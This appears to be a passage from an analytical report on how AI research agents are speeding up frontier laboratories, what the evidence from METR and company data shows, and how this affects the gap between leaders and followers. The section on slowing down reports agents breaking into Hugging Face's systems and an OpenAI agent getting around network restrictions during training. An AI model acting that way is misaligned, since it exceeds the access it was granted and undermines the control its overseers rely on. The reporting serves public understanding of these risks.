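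Agents need inference compute to run and experiment compute to test their ideas, and either can run short. A laboratory that uses all its chips for agents ends up with a long list of untested ideas, while one that uses them all for experiments depends on its human staff for ideas again. Cunningham and colleagues list both kinds of compute as possible bottlenecks, along with data, training compute and the human judgement that agents may lack.

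Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. OpenAI didn't say what the share was, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that agents still cost much less than staff or experiments.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects compute for experiments to run short. It estimates that a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people alive, would speed up progress only 25 times, because they would have to wait for chips. It concludes that if China had two to four times as much human talent as the United States, the advantage would "barely" register. That doesn't follow from its estimate. If every doubling of talent helped equally, two to four times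 the talent would speed up research by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and the first doublings should help more than the later ones. But the estimate does suggest that a laboratory can add AI agents much faster than it can make good use of them.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day that spring as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

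Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. Because the test included only moments when people had chosen badly, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic still considers research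 taste a human advantage. Advocates of the talent argument value this skill, so agents have so far replaced the researchers who were easiest to replace.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. By this measure Claude, supervised by humans, "led" under 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. Even if that 26 per cent of the work took no time at all, and nothing else changed, the company would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude's help with the other 74 per cent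 would add to that gain.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". The term refers to agents that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Jungco's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure that measures how long the agents worked, not how much they achieved. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. According to The Information, Sam Altman predicted in October 2025 that OpenAI would have such an intern by September 2026, and by OpenAI's own measurements it did.

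### An outside look at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether any of this speeds up a whole company comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. Its report of 5 November found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI the factor was 1.9, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

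Anthropic had earlier said it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. METR's central figures are compatible with that. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, though, AI alone would have more than doubled the pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

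The estimates rose quickly during the autumn. Anthropic's documentation gave a factor of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models, three of which finished training between July and October. People who compared only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

METR's conclusions have serious limits. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during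 the investigation and has little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, followers could copy some of the ways Anthropic uses its agents, as they have copied training methods.

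### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity. The first is set at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI. For the product of the three to exceed 1, the middle term must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one ECI point better must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

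To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when agents were of little proven use, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's researchers had reported producing four times as much with AI as without it. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

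They warn that an acceleration could be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that cost 1 unit each, and agents can improve only one of them. If they make that one ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even if they made it free, the total would still be 1 unit, and progress would stall until somebody improved the other process.

Tadepalli divides AI's contribution into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces per unit of inference compute. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if

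the smaller of (efficiency return, capability return) > 1

Each return compares how fast AI improves in that respect with how fast research effort has grown. Efficiency gains alone aren't enough, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because the same chips must then cover more tasks. He puts the capability return at 3.45 and the efficiency return at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations, which allow for uncertainty in the data, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent.

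Tadepalli does not present the 49 per cent as a probability, and he leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which may be the tightest limit. Still, his result suggests that followers have a chance to catch up. If the compute needed to run research agents limits progress, compute-saving methods like DeepSeek's let a developer run more agents on the same chips, although the leaders can use the same methods on far more chips.

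### Further behind, or closer?

The lag can change long before progress becomes self-sustaining. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain one ECI point a month, and the follower starts seven points behind. The table shows where they stand a year later if one or both double their pace.

| Change of pace | Gap in points | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
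| Leader doubles at once | 19 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| Leader doubles at once, follower after six months | 13 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Both double at once | 7 | 3.5 months | 3.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, the backward-looking lag rises by two and a half months while the gap in points nearly triples. If the follower speeds up six months later, it ends the year fewer months behind than it started, but almost twice as far behind in points. The lag in months could therefore hold steady or shrink while the gap in what the models can do widens.

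There are good reasons to expect the gap to widen. Leaders use their best models for months before anyone else can. Cunningham and colleagues put the gain in research effort at 9 per cent per point, so a private model six points better than anything a follower can use would make research effort about 1.7 times as large. That figure rests on self-reports from Anthropic's staff. Leaders can also run more agents. And a company whose model improves can earn more and buy more chips, a feedback loop that doesn't depend on agents. Anthropic used a similar argument about automation in its 2023 pitch to investors.

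However, agents make scarce expertise easier to get. A follower that can't hire someone who has debugged a giant training run may soon be able to rent or download an agent that does the job nearly as well. ChinaTalk reports that a large grey market already resells access to Claude in China through foreign proxies. In its assessment, Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding, the skill most useful for AI research.

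Automated research would help some followers much more than others. Meta and SpaceXAI have large clusters but have struggled to find or keep experienced people, so they could use spare chips to run AI agents that do research. A developer such as Moonshot would have to take chips for its agents away from its experiments or its customers. The AI Futures Project therefore expects talent to matter less and compute to matter more. It forecast that China would stay three to six months behind through 2028, because secrets leak quickly. But it assumed that the United States would have only five times China's compute and that China would begin pooling its chips in a single national project in 2026.

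METR's evidence supports the first half of the case for a wider gap, since it shows a leader speeding up with models its rivals don't have. Nobody has published a comparable study of a follower.

### Slowing down on purpose

Leaders may also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use of tools, the Press Trust of India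 reported. Agents can't run experiments without tools, so this last pause would have stopped OpenAI's best models from doing research as well as halting their training.

These pauses probably had little effect on the lag. Even a complete two-week stop would delay a leader by only half a month, and the August pauses were partial. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by 17 November Astra's successor ranked second on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic was speeding up in the same months that Dario Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Longer pauses remain possible. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself.

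ChinaTalk considers what would happen if the United States slowed its developers by limiting their compute or their use of AI in research. It expects them to lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, since each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute before it. The formula used earlier for converting compute into months gives an idea of the size. If a leader's effective compute normally grows 13.5-fold a year, halving it costs

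12 × ln(2) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 3.2 months

once, or about half of the present American lead. A limit that stopped compute from growing would cost much more. With algorithms alone still improving threefold a year, the leader would make only about five months of its normal progress in 12, and a follower at full speed would gain seven months on it. That would use up the whole lead in about a year. The followers would probably not keep up full speed, however, because they are short of chips and would have fewer advances to copy.

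Limits on automating research would also slow a leader. If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic would slow from 1.9 times its old pace to about 1.2 times without its automated researchers. Tadepalli suggests limiting efficiency gains instead. In his model, cutting the efficiency return by about 6 per cent from its baseline would be enough to prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Such a limit would be hard to enforce when foreign developers publish efficient methods that anyone can use.

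In ChinaTalk's other scenario, the leaders keep building but hold finished models back longer for safety tests. Followers would then have less to learn from, so the true gap might widen even as the gap between public models shrank. Research agents strengthen this effect because the leader can use its unreleased model to help build the next one during the delay, while followers have only the older agents they can rent or download.
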